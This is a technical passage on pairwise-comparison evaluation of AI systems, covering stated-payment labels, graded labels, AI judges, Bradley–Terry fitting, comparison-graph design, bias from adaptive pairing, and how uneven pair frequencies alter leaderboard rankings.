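Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked labellers to choose the better answer in each pair and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The labellers informally reported that this took 6–10% longer than a plain vote. One pair, with a proper list of data structures and a reply that contained only a spreadsheet error message, received a value of 6.34. Another, with two accurate answers about the nuclear family, received 0.13.

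Five dollars is five times one dollar, whereas a 5 on a five-point scale is not five times as good as a 1. But the labellers only stated amounts and did not pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review which found that stated and real payments are usually not very different, though that evidence comes from other kinds of goods, and few people have practice in putting a price on a piece of text. The dataset also includes judgements that are not sums of money, in which labellers expressed an improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement.

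Values are harder to compare between people, because a rich labeller may offer ten times as much as a poor one for the same improvement. The researchers therefore divided each labeller's values by their standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all values by one constant changes no preference between models. However, they used a different constant for each labeller, and no two labellers judged the same pair in the training data. If one labeller received more medical prompts, or cared more about everything, the division would shrink real differences in importance. It is harmless only if the labellers' values would have had the same spread on a common scale. On a small separate set that several labellers judged, their agreement was about 67%. With a larger shared set, researchers could check the labellers' scales against each other.

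#### Predicting payments

The researchers then trained one model on the payments and another on plain votes, and used both to predict payments that were in neither training set. The model trained on payments had a 55.92% lower mean squared error. This is good evidence that the payments are not arbitrary, since a model can partly predict them from the text, but weak evidence that they measure quality better than votes do, because only one of the models was trained on the kind of label used in the test.

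Squared error also penalises predictions that are spread too widely, even when they contain the same information as less spread-out ones. Suppose payments and predictions both have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The mean squared error is then 1.40. Multiplying the predictions by 0.3 lowers the error by 35%, to 0.91, without changing how they rank any pair. A fairer test would rescale each model's predictions to minimise their squared error before comparing them, or would predict something that neither model had trained on.

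The logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model describes the noise in judging one pair. It does not restrict how strength of preference varies from one pair to another. Whitfill and Slocum found that the payments do not follow a logistic distribution, but this is not evidence against the model, as they took it to be.

#### Training with payments

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on votes using a Bradley–Terry formula. Three experiments compared DPO with a version that fits the payments instead.

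The first is the most relevant because it checks the methods against labellers' preferences between whole models. Two artificial models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which one they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, the payment version favoured the preferred model 90% of the time and DPO 83%. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%, which add up to more than 100% because either choice counts as correct when the labeller is indifferent. This supports the central claim that amounts help with trade-offs between prompts. The result calls for caution because the labellers who gave the overall verdicts had also stated the payments, and because the researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it showed promising results.

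The second experiment used a reward model instead of people to supply exact differences in quality. The payment version reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, but human labellers would never supply such precise amounts.

The third used the real payments to train Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The payment version and DPO agreed with the labellers' choices about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each pair was weighted by its payment, the payment version led by 56.7% to 52.8%. DPO was better on purely stylistic differences, by 66.7% to 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a test that counts wins against GPT-4, the payment version won 5.9% of contests and DPO won 3.8%. The pattern fits the theory, because training with payments put more emphasis on the differences that labellers valued most, but the gains are modest.

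### Graded answers

A compromise that takes less effort is to let judges say whether an answer is "slightly better" or "much better". The spelling fix and the medical correction may both win 99% of votes, but judges will probably call only the medical correction "much better".

The labels give an order of sizes, not the sizes themselves. An analyst who counts "slightly" as 1 and "much" as 3 has made up the ratio. One alternative is to assume that judges say "much better" when the difference they perceive exceeds some cut-off c, so that

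P(A much better than B) = F(s_A − s_B − c)

where F is the link function from the previous section. With the logistic curve, a lead of 1.15 logits and a cut-off of 2, judges would call A much better 30% of the time and slightly better 46% of the time. A fit can estimate c together with the scores. The result still depends on the chosen curve, and on judges meaning roughly the same thing by "much".

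Shah and colleagues analysed an idealised version of graded labels, in which judges state the size of each difference with normally distributed noise. The error in the fitted scores then stays bounded however far apart the items are. With plain votes, the worst-case error grows without limit as the possible distance between items grows, because a very unequal pair gets the same vote nearly every time. Graded labels only partly share this advantage, since all differences beyond the highest cut-off get the same label.

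### AI judges

Findings about people may not apply to AI judges, which have their own difficulties with numerical ratings. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100 and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. When asked to compare the two responses, it almost always preferred one, and on 7,000 pairs these comparisons recovered differences that the ties had hidden.

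*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) found comparison much more reliable than separate scoring for judging how closely a reply matched the approach of a human reference reply, for instance whether it comforted or challenged the person. Two AI judges, Gemma and Qwen, assessed six candidate replies to each of 300 requests for personal advice. Their assessments correlated at 0.71 when they compared candidates directly with the reference, and at 0.36 when they scored each reply separately. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about seven judgements per reply with separate scoring, but only 1.6 with direct comparison. The comparisons also matched human rankings more often, 73% of the time against 63–69% for separate scoring.

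These figures do not show that comparison is better for judging quality. On the quality of advice, separate scores were fairly consistent between the two judges, with correlations of 0.59 among replies from one model and 0.78 between models. Training on the replies judged best under each format improved truthfulness by almost the same amount. The comparisons were also graded, from −2 to +2, so part of the benefit may come from the grading or from having a reference reply to look at.

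In some studies, comparison does worse than scoring each item separately. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had AI models judge how fearful, negative or opinionated political texts were in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. Comparisons beat raw scores from 1 to 9, which bunched on a few numbers. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it outputs one, and averaging the scores weighted by those probabilities gives a finer result. For example, a judge that gives 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8 produces a score of 7.4. With this change and five worked examples in the prompt, separate scoring generally matched or beat comparison at recovering the human judges' ordering.

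Separate scores did less well at recovering the distances between texts. With the largest Qwen model and five examples, they had a higher rank correlation with the human scores than comparisons did on all three sets of texts, such as 0.66 against 0.56 for opinionated speeches. But their typical numerical error was larger for those speeches (0.29 against 0.19) and for fearful texts. The human scores came from a Bradley–Terry fit to comparisons, which may favour the comparison method because it uses the same kind of fit. The averaging also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

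A forced choice can also make a trivial difference look decisive. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave competing answers average scores that differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. When asked to pick a winner, they still picked one, but often chose differently when asked again. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to many repeated verdicts would correctly estimate a small quality gap from these reversals, but they can't be seen in a single verdict.

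The formats also have different biases. According to the overview in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), pairwise comparisons agree better with human judgments than separate scores do, but are more sensitive to the answers' order, length and tone. Answers written to deceive the judge succeed more easily when each answer is scored separately. Running each comparison in both orders reduces the effect of order but doubles the number of comparisons.

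The table assumes a small pilot with the judges who will do the work.

| Question for the judge | Suitable when | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | Only the order or the win rate matters, or judges work quickly | Cannot weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another |
| Is it slightly or much better? | Some differences matter far more than others, and there is little extra time | "Much" varies between judges, and the labels are not amounts |
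| How good is each one, from 1 to 9? | Careful judges each rate many items, or an AI judge's score probabilities are available | Judges use scales differently, and AI scores bunch |
| How much is the improvement worth? | Someone must trade gains on different prompts against each other | Needs pairs that all labellers judge, to compare their scales |
| Which whole system do you prefer? | There are few systems and judges can use each one for a long time | Slow, and gives no amounts |

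## Planning the pairs: links between items and adaptive pairing

Once the organisers have settled what to ask the judges, they have to decide which items to put side by side. With fifty AI systems, few budgets allow many comparisons of every pair. Assume for now that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. As long as the comparison graph is connected, the choice of pairs then makes no difference to the scores that unlimited comparisons would produce. It makes a large difference to how close a limited number of comparisons comes to them. (If the model is wrong, the pair frequencies also change the scores themselves.)

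### When a score runs off to infinity

Finite scores require more than a connected graph. Ernst Zermelo (1929) and Lester Ford (1957) gave the condition that guarantees them: for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other.

An undefeated item breaks this condition because, when it forms one group by itself, the other group has no win over it. Raising its score always increases the likelihood, since its wins become more probable and it has no losses to become less probable. The same thing can happen even when every item has lost at least once. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other, C and D have each beaten the other, and A and B have won all their comparisons with C and D. The fit then pushes the scores of A and B infinitely far above those of C and D.

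When each item has few comparisons, it is common for some items to win or lose all of them. An item 2 logits better than its opponents wins each comparison 88% of the time, so it has a 28% chance of winning ten in a row. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, reanalyse a study of 150 school essays in which each essay took part in about 13 randomly chosen comparisons. Eight essays won or lost every comparison.

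The usual repair is a penalty, which adjusts each item's wins slightly before the fit. One version adds an imaginary opponent of average quality and gives every item a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss against it. An item that won ten out of ten against average opponents then has 10.25 wins and 0.25 losses, which puts it ln(10.25/0.25) = 3.7 logits, or 645 Elo points, above them. Another version, the default in some widely used software, turns ten wins out of ten into 9.7, for a lead of 604 points. The 41-point difference comes entirely from the choice of penalty, because ten straight wins suggest that the item is a good deal better than its opponents but put no upper limit on the gap. A Bayesian prior that makes very large gaps unlikely before any votes arrive has the same effect as a penalty.

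### The information in one comparison

Even when all the estimates are finite, some comparisons determine them better than others. If the win probability is p, one comparison carries

information = p(1 − p)

about the gap between the two items. That is 0.25 for an even match, 0.18 at 76%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. Information adds up over repeated comparisons, and the standard error of the gap after n of them is about

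1 / √( n × p(1 − p) )

One hundred comparisons therefore measure the gap between two equal items with a standard error of 0.2 logits, or 35 Elo points. If one item wins 90% of the time, the standard error is 58 points, and matching the precision of the even pair would take 2.8 times as many comparisons. The estimate for this lopsided pair depends on only about ten upsets, so a few more or fewer would change it a lot. In the running example, A's 200-point lead over B, estimated from 100 comparisons, has a standard error of 41 points.

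The formula also gives a rough limit on how many comparisons well-chosen pairs can save. If the items' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 Elo points, a randomly chosen pair provides about 0.17 units of information on average. Perfectly even matches would provide 0.25, so they would reach the same precision with about a third fewer comparisons. If the standard deviation is 2 logits (347 points), the average for random pairs falls to 0.12, and the possible saving grows to half or a little more.

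### Chains, stars and full schedules

Comparisons with other items also help to measure the gap between two items' scores. Each compared pair can be treated as a wire in an electrical circuit, with a resistance equal to the variance 1/(n × p(1 − p)). Variances add along a chain of comparisons, as resistances do in series. Separate routes between the same two items act like wires in parallel, so their information adds.

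Suppose there are 300 comparisons to spend on four equally good items, A, B, C and D.

- **Chain.** Each of the links A–B, B–C and C–D gets 100 comparisons and has a variance of 1/(100 × 0.25) = 0.04. The gap between A and D has three times that variance, 0.12, for a standard error of 0.35 logits, or 60 Elo points.
- **Star.** Each of the others meets only B, 100 times. Any two outer items are two links apart, so the variance is 0.08 and the standard error is 49 points.
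- **All six pairs.** Each pair gets 50 comparisons, so the direct link between A and B has a variance of 0.08. The detours through C and D have variances of 0.16 each. Adding the information gives 1/0.08 + 1/0.16 + 1/0.16 = 25, so the variance is 0.04 and the standard error is 35 points.

When all six pairs are compared, 50 direct comparisons of A and B plus the indirect evidence are as good as 100 direct comparisons alone. The table also includes a ring, which is the chain plus a link from D back to A.

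| Design | Comparisons per link | Largest standard error between two items (Elo points) | Second-smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 100 | 60 | 0.20 |
| Star | 100 | 49 | 0.33 |
| Ring | 75 | 40 | 0.50 |
| All six pairs | 50 | 35 | 0.67 |

The last column comes from the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with one row and one column per item. Its diagonal holds the share of all comparisons that involve each item, and the other entries hold the negative of each pair's share. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change any comparison. The second-smallest, λ₂, measures how well the comparisons determine the pattern of score differences that is hardest to recover from them. On the chain, that pattern is a steady slope from one end to the other. If the graph is in separate pieces, λ₂ is 0.

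Shah and colleagues use this eigenvalue to bound the error for any number of items. With d items and n comparisons, the total squared error of a maximum likelihood fit is at most a constant times

d / (λ₂ × n)

and no design can have a worst-case error below another constant times d²/n. Since λ₂ can never exceed 2/(d − 1), the value that a full schedule reaches, a design is close to the best possible if its λ₂ shrinks no faster than 1/d as items are added. The star passes this test. So do expander graphs, in which each item has only a few opponents but no large group is nearly cut off from the rest.

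On a chain or a ring, λ₂ shrinks as 1/d³. If the number of items doubles, these designs need at least four times as many comparisons to keep the same average error per item, whereas a good design needs only twice as many. A design that compares every pair within each of two groups, but has only a single link between the groups, does as badly as a chain. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, this design and the chain had the largest errors, and the star and the full schedule had the smallest.

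Bounds of this kind omit constant factors, which matter in practice. With equally good items, the variance between two outer items of a star is twice what a full schedule would give. A star also depends on a well-chosen centre. Arena-Hard is a star with GPT-4 at the centre. The Mistral model trained on stated payments had a win rate of 5.9%, so the information from each of its contests was 0.056, less than a quarter of that from an even match.

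Comparing every pair of fifty AI systems once takes 1,225 comparisons, while giving each system six opponents takes 150. Choosing those opponents at random usually produces an expander, the design that Shah and colleagues prefer when comparisons are scarce.

### Close opponents or distant ones

Comparisons between evenly matched items give the most information, but comparing each item only with its nearest neighbours leaves distant items linked through a chain. Suppose A is 400 points above C and B is halfway between them. Comparing A and C directly 200 times measures their gap with a standard error of 43 points, even though A wins 91% of the time. Splitting the 200 comparisons equally between A and B and B and C gives a standard error of 58 points. The split is more precise only when A and C are more than about 580 points apart and A wins over 96% of the time. However, it also measures B's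 score, so the best design for a whole list of items lies somewhere between comparing only neighbours and comparing only distant items.

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that has to make this choice continually. It collects votes inside two apps, one for chatting with AI characters and one for practical tasks, and had 501,003 usable comparisons of 49 models by July 2025.

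A new model starts with placement matches, which follow a binary search through the ranking. It plays a fixed number of comparisons against the model in the middle, then moves to the upper or lower half depending on the result and plays the middle model there. The search ends when the win rate is close to 50% or fewer than three models remain. The last opponent's rating and the win rate against it give the new model its first rating. This rating is provisional because an unlucky early result can send the model into the wrong half.

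After that, the platform uses proximity sampling, which pairs models only if their ratings differ by less than a set threshold. Within that limit, it favours the pairs it has compared least often. As a result, nearly all comparisons are between models with similar ratings. The exceptions come mostly from placement matches and from technical failures, when Qwen2.5-Max replaces a model that does not respond. These accidental links between models with distant ratings probably improve the comparison graph.

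To choose the threshold, Wang and colleagues simulated 100 models with ratings between 400 and 1400. The estimates were most accurate with a threshold of about 150 points. Smaller thresholds left the graph too weakly connected, and larger ones used comparisons on pairs whose winner was already predictable. In a related calculation based on p(1 − p), proximity sampling reduced the total variance relative to random pairing by 37% with 10,000 comparisons and by 32% with a million. However, the simulation paired models by their true ratings, which a real platform can only estimate.

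### Choosing pairs as the results arrive

Proximity sampling is a form of adaptive pairing, which chooses the next pair based on earlier results. A Swiss tournament, often used in chess, is a simpler form. The first round is random, and each later round pairs items with the same number of wins so far, or as close to it as possible. It doesn't require fitting scores between rounds.

Other methods calculate which comparison would be most useful. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) tested several on simulated rankings of 5 to 25 items. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome recovered the order best when the judges' noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise level, choosing the pair expected to separate the whole set of items most clearly worked better, perhaps because a very uncertain outcome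 may simply reflect erratic judging when noise is that high.

A rule that always picks the pair that looks most useful can leave some pairs out entirely. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that adaptive pairing still recovers the true scores in the long run if every pair keeps getting at least some fixed share of the comparisons. Mixing in occasional random pairs is enough to ensure this.

Much larger savings are possible when the organisers want only the best few items. A company that wants the five best of fifty models doesn't need the exact order of the bottom thirty. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for the fewest comparisons that identify the top k items with a chosen chance of error. Any mistake in the top k must reverse at least one "boundary pair", meaning one item inside the top k and one outside it. The company's choice of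 five models from fifty has 225 such pairs.

The method treats the choice of comparisons as a game against an opponent who picks the boundary pair that is easiest to confuse. After every vote, the algorithm updates the scores, estimates which boundary pairs are easiest to confuse, and favours comparisons that would settle their order. It spreads a shrinking share of comparisons evenly over all pairs, in case the current estimates are misleading. The algorithm stops when reversing any boundary pair would make the recorded votes much less probable.

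Goldberger and Rudi prove that no method can need fewer comparisons on average than theirs as the permitted error approaches zero. In simulations with a permitted error of 1%, their method needed fewer comparisons than earlier ones when scores were drawn at random from a fixed range. One earlier method, SEEKS, repeatedly compares items with a pivot near the boundary and sets aside those that are clearly above or below it. When items were equally spaced and adding more widened the total range, the new method needed more comparisons as the list grew, but SEEKS did not. The new method's stopping rule becomes too cautious when scores are far apart.

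### Why adaptive pairing stretches the scale

It might seem that the fit should take the pairing rule into account, since the data now influence which data come next. The likelihood shows that it need not. The probability of the whole record is a product over rounds:

P(record) = ∏ P(pairs in this round | earlier results) × P(results in this round | pairs, scores)

The first factor depends on results that the organisers have already recorded. Once those are known, the unknown scores have no further influence on the pairing, so the factor is the same for every candidate set of scores and drops out of the maximisation. Identical votes therefore give identical estimates under random and adaptive pairing. (This fails if the organisers also choose pairs using private information about quality that is missing from the record.)

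However, adaptive pairing makes some records more common than others, and the estimates are then wrong on average. The same can happen when estimating a coin's chance of heads. If someone tosses a fair coin a fixed number of times and reports the share of heads, their reports will average 0.5. If they instead stop at the first head, the share will average 0.69. The share of heads is the maximum likelihood estimate in both cases, so the same tosses would give the same figure. Hamilton and Tawn draw a similar analogy.

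Swiss-tournament pairing stretches the score scale because luck affects both an item's own results and the apparent strength of its opponents. An item that wins its first few comparisons by chance is then paired with other items that have also been lucky. If it wins again, its fitted score rises as if it had beaten strong opponents, although part of their apparent strength is luck. The reverse happens to items that start badly, so the top scores come out too high and the bottom ones too low.

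Hamilton and Tawn measured the effect of pairing by simulating 100 items whose scores had a standard deviation of 2 logits. Each item took part in 20 comparisons, and they ran 1,000 simulated assessments for each of three score distributions under both random and Swiss pairing. With random pairs, all four penalties they tried kept the bias small. With Swiss pairs, only one penalty recovered the true spread, and it still left some bias at the extremes.

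#### The essay experiment

The problem led to a dispute in education, where adaptive pairing has a longer history. Tom Bramley reported in 2015 that adaptive pairing inflated the usual reliability statistic in simulations. Alastair Pollitt, who had proposed the adaptive method, replied that the simulations were unrealistic. Bramley and Sylvia Vitello then collected real judgements of 150 essays from GCSE English, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. One group of examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 judgements per essay, and a separate group judged random pairs, with about 13.

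Bramley and Vitello published standard deviations of essay quality of 4.65 logits for the adaptive pairs and 1.77 for the random ones. The two should have been about the same if adaptive pairing were harmless. All the judgements together, about 31 per essay, gave 1.52, so the adaptive scale was about three times too wide. If the stretch were uniform, a true lead of 200 Elo points would appear as 612, raising the apparent win probability from 76% to 97%.

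The table shows what happened when Hamilton and Tawn refitted the same judgements with different penalties.

| Penalty | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, apparently none | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Firth's general correction for small-sample bias | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Adjustment based on the item's share of wins | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Imaginary average opponent | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
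| Extra wins and losses against every other item, weight 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| The same, weight 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The third row explains much of the problem. Under adaptive pairing, even the best items win only a little more than half of their comparisons, because they are repeatedly paired with one another. For an item that wins 60% of its comparisons, the penalty in the third row removes only 0.06 of a win. The penalty in the fifth row depends instead on the item's average win probability against all the others under the fitted scores. If that average is 95%, the penalty removes 0.27 of a win.

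However, no single weight works in every case. A weight of 0.5 corrected the scores from adaptive pairing but shrank those from random pairing too much, and nobody would have known which weight to choose without the other judgements.

#### Inflated reliability

The stretched scale also made the assessment look more reliable than it was. Scale separation reliability, the standard statistic in this field, is

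1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the fitted scores)

Reliability is meant to give the share of the observed variation in scores that reflects real differences. If the average squared standard error is 0.5, a standard deviation of 1.52 logits gives a reliability of 0.78, and one of 4.65 gives 0.98. Standard errors also grow when the scale is stretched, but evidently not enough to stop reliability from rising. Bramley and Vitello found a higher reliability for the adaptive judgements alone than for all the judgements together, although discarding more than half of the data should not make the scores more trustworthy.

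Companies took the concern seriously. Hamilton and Tawn report that Digital Assess, which runs one of the main platforms for this kind of marking, made its pairing less adaptive. No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own.

### Repairing the scale

Organisers can check the scale by choosing some pairs at random. They fit scores to the adaptive comparisons alone, then test how well the gaps between scores predict the results of the random comparisons. To measure any stretch, they multiply every gap by a constant b and find the value of b that predicts those results best. This value will be near 1 if the scale is right, and near one third if it is three times too wide. For items with a true standard deviation of 200 Elo points, about 200 random comparisons would reveal a threefold stretch beyond reasonable doubt. Ordinary estimation error also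 lowers b somewhat, so a value slightly below 1 is not a concern. The random pairs also add long links to the graph.

Hamilton and Tawn prefer to estimate the bias by simulation and subtract it. The analyst fits the scores, treats them as true, and simulates the whole assessment many times with the same pairing rule, keeping only the first round of pairs fixed. If an item has a fitted score of 3.0 but averages 3.8 in the simulations, the estimated bias is 0.8 and the corrected score is 2.2. With 40 simulations per assessment, this removed nearly all the bias under Swiss pairing, whichever penalty the researchers started from. The correction works only if the analyst knows the exact pairing rule. Hamilton and Tawn could not apply it to the essays because the details of the pairing algorithm were unavailable, which is a good reason for anyone who runs an adaptive scheme to publish its pairing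 rule.

Reliability should be checked in a way that does not depend on the spread of the fitted scores. The simplest way is to have a second group of judges compare the same items, in pairs chosen without using the first group's results, and then correlate the two sets of scores. Splitting the judges of a single adaptive assessment into halves is not an adequate substitute, because each half's results helped choose the pairs that the other half saw.

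### Whether the savings are worth it

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) make the largest recent claim for adaptive pairing in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*. They simulated 100 items and compared several ways of choosing pairs and calculating scores. Their best method, a Swiss tournament that favours pairs with a high p(1 − p), needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons, while a Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. They call this an 86% gain in efficiency.

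That figure is hard to explain by better pairs alone. The items had a standard deviation of 200 points, and at that spread, pairing evenly matched items should save about a third of the comparisons. The simulation included ties, so the limit does not carry over exactly, but much of the 86% probably comes from differences in how the methods turned results into scores. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos also judged each method by the correlation between estimated and true values, and Jayasinghe and colleagues judged theirs by the order of the items. Neither measure changes if every estimated gap is three times too large. Wang and colleagues measured errors in the ratings themselves, but they paired items by true ratings, so lucky results could not affect an item's later opponents and cause the stretch. Their 37% is in line with what the information formula allows and is probably the best guide to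 the saving, before any comparisons are set aside for random checks.

The bias typically shrinks in proportion to the number of comparisons per item, faster than random error, which shrinks with the square root of that number. The essays had about 14 judgements each under adaptive pairing. Models on Inclusion Arena average about 20,000 comparisons each, so the bias should be negligible for established models, though perhaps not for one that has just finished its placement matches. Individual AI answers are more like the essays, because there are often thousands of them to compare and each gets only a few comparisons.

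Stretching all the scores uniformly doesn't change the order of the items, so someone who wants a ranking or a shortlist can get most of the savings in comparisons from adaptive pairing with little risk. Researchers who want to publish the gaps between scores from a small adaptive study should correct for the pairing rule and use some of the comparisons on random pairs.

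## When uneven sampling of pairs changes the ranking

If the Bradley–Terry model is right, comparing some pairs far more often than others only makes the fitted scores less precise. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that the fitted scores converge to the true ones under general fixed schedules of comparisons.

This guarantee no longer holds under misfit, when no set of scores, one per item, reproduces the true win probabilities. The fitted scores are then only the closest approximation, and which scores are closest depends on how often each pair is compared. Two platforms that compare pairs at different frequencies could therefore publish different rankings of the same systems, even with unlimited votes from the same users.

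### Three systems that no scores can fit

Suppose A beats B in 55% of comparisons, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 90%. A beats both B and C, so there is no cycle. But if the odds of A beating C equaled the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C, A would beat C 92% of the time rather than 60%.

Judges who disagree with one another can easily produce such results. A might be a terse assistant that divides opinion, while B and C are both chatty and B is usually the more accurate. These four groups of judges, each perfectly consistent, give exactly the win rates above:

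| Share of judges | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 55% | A, B, C |
| 5% | B, A, C |
| 30% | B, C, A |
| 10% | C, B, A |

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of influence hidden context, meaning something that affects the votes but is not an input to the scoring model. Here, the hidden context is the identity of the judge.

### The closest approximation depends on the pair frequencies

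Write fᵢⱼ for the share of all comparisons that are between items i and j, pᵢⱼ for the true probability that i beats j, and qᵢⱼ for the probability that the fitted scores give. With unlimited votes, maximum likelihood picks the scores that minimise

L = Σ fᵢⱼ [ −pᵢⱼ ln qᵢⱼ − (1 − pᵢⱼ) ln(1 − qᵢⱼ) ]

with one term per pair. Adding and subtracting the same expression with p in place of q inside the logarithms splits this into two parts:

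L = constant + Σ fᵢⱼ D(pᵢⱼ, qᵢⱼ)

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

The constant measures how unpredictable the votes are and doesn't depend on the scores. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a more general form of this decomposition that also covers reward models, where the scores depend on a prompt.

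If some set of scores makes every q equal to its p, every D is zero and those scores minimize the sum whatever the frequencies are. If no such scores exist, reducing the mismatch on one pair increases it on another, and the frequencies determine which mismatches matter most.

In the example, scores that put A 35 Elo points above B, and B 382 above C, exactly reproduce the win rates for A against B and B against C, but give a D of 0.37 for A against C. If all three pairs are equally frequent, the average mismatch is 0.124. The best scores for equal frequencies spread the error over all three pairs and reduce the average to 0.039. But if only 1% of comparisons are between A and C, and the other two pairs share the rest equally, the first set of scores has an average mismatch of 0.004 and the second set 0.041.

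The table shows the scores that unlimited votes would produce under six schedules, with A set to 1000.

| Share of comparisons: A–B, A–C, B–C | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1000 | 1051 | 834 | B, by 51 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 1000 | 1000 | 809 | Tie |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1000 | 979 | 799 | A, by 21 |
| Only A–B and B–C | 1000 | 965 | 583 | A, by 35 |
| Only A–B and A–C | 1000 | 965 | 930 | A, by 35 |
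| Only A–C and B–C | 1000 | 1311 | 930 | B, by 311 |

A's score ranges from 35 points above B's to 311 points below it, although users' preferences are the same throughout. When A and B meet more than three times as often as each of them meets C, A moves into first place. A platform that prioritises close matches, as Inclusion Arena does, could produce such a schedule without anyone intending to favour A.

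In the last three rows, the fit can adjust the score gap for each compared pair separately, so it reproduces those pairs' win rates perfectly. The error is entirely in the pair that nobody compared, so an analyst couldn't detect it from the votes alone. For example, the scores in the bottom row imply that B beats A 86% of the time, when it actually wins 45%.

### A test with known answers

When every pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores imply that A beats B 43% of the time, A beats C 72% and B beats C 78%. Each figure is 12 percentage points from the true rate. A does better against B than the scores imply, B does better against C, and C does better against A, so the errors cancel in each item's total number of wins. Because the fitted scores depend only on those totals, three systems whose true win rates were 43%, 72% and 78% would get the same scores.

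Pukdee and colleagues use the same method in a synthetic test. They start with win probabilities that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, for 16 items whose true scores lie between −1 and 1. They then shift the probabilities around triangles of items while keeping each item's total win probability unchanged. The model no longer fits, but its closest approximation to the probabilities stays the same. They train small neural networks on votes from each version.

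| | Error in scores, 128 votes | Error in scores, 131,072 votes | Error in win probabilities, 128 votes | Error in win probabilities, 131,072 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fits | 0.24 | 0.10 | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Model does not fit | 0.25 | 0.07 | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

In both versions, the learned scores approach the same target, as the theorem predicts. They don't recover the altered win probabilities, because no scores could reproduce them. The test keeps the pair frequencies fixed, so it confirms what the fit converges to under one schedule. It doesn't measure how far a different schedule would move the fit, and that part rests on the mathematics. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that different sampling policies can produce different leaderboard rankings, even with unlimited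 data, if the model is wrong and the analysis ignores unequal frequencies.

### Equal frequencies give the Borda order

B comes first under equal frequencies because it has the highest Borda score, which is an item's average win probability against its rivals. B's score is (0.45 + 0.90)/2 = 0.675, A's is (0.55 + 0.60)/2 = 0.575 and C's is 0.25. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair is equally frequent and votes are unlimited, Bradley–Terry scores always put the items in the same order as their Borda scores, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is true.

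The proof assumes that every pair of items is compared equally often, and it uses the fact that the fit makes each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. If the fit scores one item above another, the higher-scored item has a better chance than the other against any third item, and a better than even chance against the other item itself. It therefore has more expected wins, and so more actual wins. Because every pair is compared equally often, actual wins are proportional to the Borda score.

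The last step fails when the pairs are compared with unequal frequency. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, split 800, 100 and 100 as in the table's third row. A and B each take part in 900. A wins 440 + 60 = 500 of them and B wins 360 + 90 = 450. A's narrow advantage over B counts eight times as much as B's much greater success against C, so A ranks first despite its lower Borda score.

The equivalence is also specific to maximum likelihood. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024), whose analysis relies on Markov-chain scoring, shows that a small departure from the model can make the Bradley–Terry and Borda orders disagree. The departure required shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of items n grows.

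The Borda order ranks systems by how well they do against an average rival from the list, which is not the right criterion for every choice. The equal-frequency scores would mislead someone choosing only between A and B, because they put B ahead although 55% of judges prefer A. But comparing all pairs equally often gives the ranking a definite meaning that does not depend on the platform's scheduling.

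### Reweighting

An organiser who has already collected uneven data can still aim for the equal-frequency scores. Reweighting counts each comparison in inverse proportion to how often its pair was sampled, so a vote on pair i and j gets a weight of 1/fᵢⱼ. The frequencies then cancel from the sum that the fit minimises:

Σ fᵢⱼ × (1/fᵢⱼ) × D(pᵢⱼ, qᵢⱼ) = Σ D(pᵢⱼ, qᵢⱼ)

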